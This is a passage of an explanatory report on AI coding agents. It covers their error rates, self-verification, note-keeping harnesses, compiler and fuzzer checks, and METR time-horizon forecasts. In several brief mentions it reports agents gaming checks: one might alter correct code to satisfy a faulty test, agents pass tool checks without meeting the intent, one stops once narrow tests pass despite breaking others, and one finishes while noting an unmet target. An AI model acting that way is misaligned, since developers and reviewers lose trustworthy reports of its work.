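An agent that kept making mistakes at the present rate would have to catch and repair nearly nine in ten of them, while leaving its correct work alone, for 90% of BOBA-Bench's chains to succeed. Even when told which tests had failed, the two models that Cuadron and Gupta tested repaired fewer than half of their misses.

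Those repairs depended on information about the failure. Cuadron and Gupta also restarted agents on the same faulty code without telling them anything had failed, which did not help. They urge model developers to put as much effort into teaching models to certify a request as to carry it out.

An agent's tests also matter after the request is finished, because they join the project's test suite. In dotnet/runtime, 65.7% of the lines in the agent's merged pull requests were test code, compared with 49.9% in a sample of those written by people. Maintainers read those tests before accepting them. If nobody did, tests based on an agent's misreading of a request would enter the suite. A later agent that got the behaviour right would see a test fail, and might change its correct code to make the test pass.

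### Keeping track of the project

Agents also forget. Carlini's agents kept notes and Bun's shared a rulebook, but neither project measured what the documents were worth. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, tested a more organised version of the same idea. Their system adds four records to Claude Code, and the agent has to keep them up to date:

- The task state gives the current problem and the agent's best guess about it.
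- The event log lists findings, edits, test results and decisions, with reasons.
- The relation notes list the callers, tests and documents that a change may affect, and whether the agent has dealt with them.
- The procedure guidance lists approaches that keep failing and tells the agent when to avoid them.

A program copies the most recent and relevant entries into a short "working brief" for the model. Zou and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented task, in which an agent adds an argument to a function called `load_config`:

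1. The harness searches the repository and finds a service, a command-line tool, a test and a README that may need to change.
2. The agent updates the service and notes that it hasn't yet looked at the command-line tool.
3. Later edits fill the brief, which shows only recent events, and the note about the tool drops out of it. The note is still in the full log.
4. The agent starts rereading the same file. The harness counts this as a sign of trouble and starts a separate session, which reads the full log, finds the unfinished tool and puts it back in the brief.
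5. Before finishing, the agent goes through its relation notes and either makes each remaining change or writes down why it isn't needed.

The search in step 1 resembles CodePlan's. It runs when an agent changes a function's arguments, deletes a source file, or replaces a file in a way that changes or removes definitions. It doesn't normally run when an agent edits only the body of a function, which is a large gap. Changing `job_duration` from seconds to milliseconds is that kind of edit, so the harness would probably not look for the status page or the alert.

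Zou and colleagues compared plain Claude Code with the full system on three benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both:

| Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: chains of refactorings completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: checks on imports, calls and documentation | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Five long tasks in a terminal: average score out of 1 | 0.427 | 0.576 |
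| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: regressions | 16 | 23 |

The second row comes closest to global consistency because it covers the follow-up work that agents in SWE-Bench ProMax often left out. The gains came from imports and documentation, while the score for updating calls stayed at 93.3%.

The other gains are small. The percentages correspond to 6 completed chains out of 17 instead of 5, and 45 fixed bugs out of 114 instead of 40. Either difference could be due to chance. Keeping the records also made the agent take 28% longer on ChainSWE and 38% longer on RefactorBench.

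The extra regressions suggest that better notes don't stop an agent from breaking things. The agent may have caused more of them simply because fixing more bugs meant editing more code, but Zou and colleagues didn't test that explanation. In one of their examples, both versions of the agent first fixed a bug in sqlglot, a tool that translates between database languages, by changing too much shared code. Plain Claude Code ran the tests for the language in the request and stopped when they passed, although it had broken ten other tests. The agent with StateHarness followed the harness's instruction to rerun the tests for every file it had changed. An existing test for another database language failed, so the agent narrowed its fix.

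An agent can also record a problem without fixing it. In another task, the agent had to reproduce a compression method and got 56.67 bits per value, while the target was 57.50. It wrote down the mismatch, noted that more work might be needed, and finished anyway.

Zou and colleagues gave the agent all the bugs in a ChainSWE chain at once and let it work through them in one session. The records started empty each time, so the experiment didn't test whether they help a later agent that remembers nothing. Records might help such an agent most, since BOBA-Bench's agents seemed to do better in one long conversation than when they started fresh for each request.

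### Turning design rules into checks

Notes work only if an agent reads and obeys them. Before he ported Bun, Sumner planned to fix its memory bugs by staying with Zig and writing rules that required "smart pointers", special types that count how many parts of the program are using a value. But people have to enforce a style guide, usually in code review, and Google's guide for C++ alone runs to 31,000 words. He decided that "compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide", and Rust's compiler already enforced most of the rules he wanted.

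Part of a compiler's advantage is that it reports errors before the program runs. For the Zig version, Bun's team also used a memory checker, which finds errors only when a test runs the faulty code, and a fuzzer, which ran already merged code on random inputs. The team still kept finding memory bugs.

A fuzzer, by contrast, doesn't need anyone to write down the right answers, because a crash on any input shows that something is wrong. Since the port, Bun's fuzzers have run its parsers 100 billion times. They send each bug they find to Claude to fix, and people review the fix. This had led to about 15 pull requests by July. The method does not catch a parser that returns the wrong answer without crashing.

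A team can write similar checks of its own. The video company's `Milliseconds` type would be one. Another would be a script that fails the build whenever a file other than `sms.py` contacts the text-message provider directly. An agent that broke either rule would find out within minutes, even if it had never read the rule.

Tools can get agents to follow rules, but agents can pass a tool's checks without doing what its makers wanted, as they did when Chapados and colleagues had them reduce erosion. Some design principles also can't be written as a script. Parnas, for example, advised programmers to hide the decisions that are likely to change, and no tool can identify those decisions.

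### Noticing that a request is incomplete

The benchmarks in the table don't let an agent ask anyone questions. GPT-5 lost points in the library-writing experiment because it kept pausing for a user who didn't exist. None of the nine cases measured how much an agent gains by asking a good question, although some results indicate how much the answers might help. When researchers added missing information to SWE-Milestone's requirements, the first round of revisions changed scores by about 5 points.

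Unclear requests are common even when people work hard to avoid them. Cuadron and Gupta had two models try every description in BOBA-Bench without seeing the tests, and together the models solved 78%. Models then searched the remaining descriptions for behaviour that the tests required but the text left out. Even after the descriptions had been rewritten several times, about one in six of the failures looked like a mismatch between a test and its description.

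A conflict with an existing test is one easily detected sign of a doubtful request. The agent that made .NET reject patterns such as `^*` and the one that broke its own work in lkml both ran into tests that contradicted what someone had asked for. A harness could make an agent stop and ask whenever a request conflicts with a test that the request doesn't mention. Someone would have to answer, and in a project with many outdated tests the questions would soon become a nuisance. The rule also would not have helped in cleo, where no visible test covered the behaviour that the agent destroyed.

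### What METR's time horizons measure

People who expect agents to overcome these problems soon often point to METR's time horizons. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people take to do each one. It then has a model attempt them all and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. If a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, 70% of four-hour tasks and half of twelve-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is twelve hours. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and the model may finish the same tasks much faster.

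METR's published time horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

This is good evidence that agents can do longer pieces of work, but weak evidence about global consistency, because METR's tasks are self-contained. The agent gets what it needs at the start, and an automatic scorer grades the result once. There is usually no billing service in another repository, no maintainer who remembers why a test exists, and no later request that depends on the design. The time a task takes is also a poor guide to how much else the change must be consistent with. A person might take two days to write a standalone program and ten seconds to make the one-line edit to `job_duration`.

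The 50% threshold matters too, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on each of ten successive tasks would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries, if its failures were independent. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, but at that success rate the agent would still get all ten right only about one time in nine.

The newest values are the least reliable. METR's task suite has few very long tasks, so when a model succeeds on almost everything, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a few results and on the curve shape METR assumes. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and gave the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". In March, it corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

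### Automated coders, or a human bottleneck

Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect the trend to continue. In *When AI builds itself*, from June, Anthropic wrote that if the trend continues, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project expects an automated coder within a few years, meaning a system that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that METR's horizons currently double every 4 to 4.5 months.

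Their case also draws on evidence beyond self-contained tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent early in 2025. BOBA-Bench offers some support too. The rate at which Anthropic's Opus models went wrong on a request fell from about 6% for Opus 4.8, released in late May, to 2.8% for Opus 5.5, released in late September. If the rate kept halving about every four months, it would reach 0.5% by the summer of 2027, and agents could finish nine chains in ten with nobody checking.

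That projection rests on two models from one company. OpenAI's models improved much less between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Faulty tests in the benchmark may cause failures on about 0.8% of requests, so even a perfect agent might never get its failure rate down to 0.5%. The leading models have improved much more slowly on SlopCodeBench, where agents have to make their own design decisions.

Cuadron and Gupta argue instead that human verification remains the bottleneck, and suggest that silent misses are a likely reason. Their strongest evidence is that models are much worse at judging code than at writing it. Opus 5.5 completed 84% of the requests in its chains, but as a reviewer it told the right version from the wrong one in only 19% of pairs. Studies of working developers also support this view. At the firm He and colleagues studied, human review didn't keep up with the extra pull requests,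 and Demirer and colleagues found far more extra commits than extra releases.

This evidence has limits too. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench judged changes to mostly small Python programs, and they couldn't consult the request's author and had no older version to compare with. Reviewers with either might do much better, as Bun's reviewers seem to have done. Review queues show that companies still want people to check the code, but they don't prove that the checking will always be necessary.

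The two sides disagree mainly about whether agents will learn to verify code as quickly as they have learned to write it. Anthropic's 80% figure doesn't answer this, because it measures who wrote the code and leaves out how much people corrected before merging it. In dotnet/runtime, people added commits to about half of the agent's merged pull requests. If AI companies published that share for their own code each month, along with the number of faults they found later, outsiders could see whether people were becoming less necessary or only checking less.
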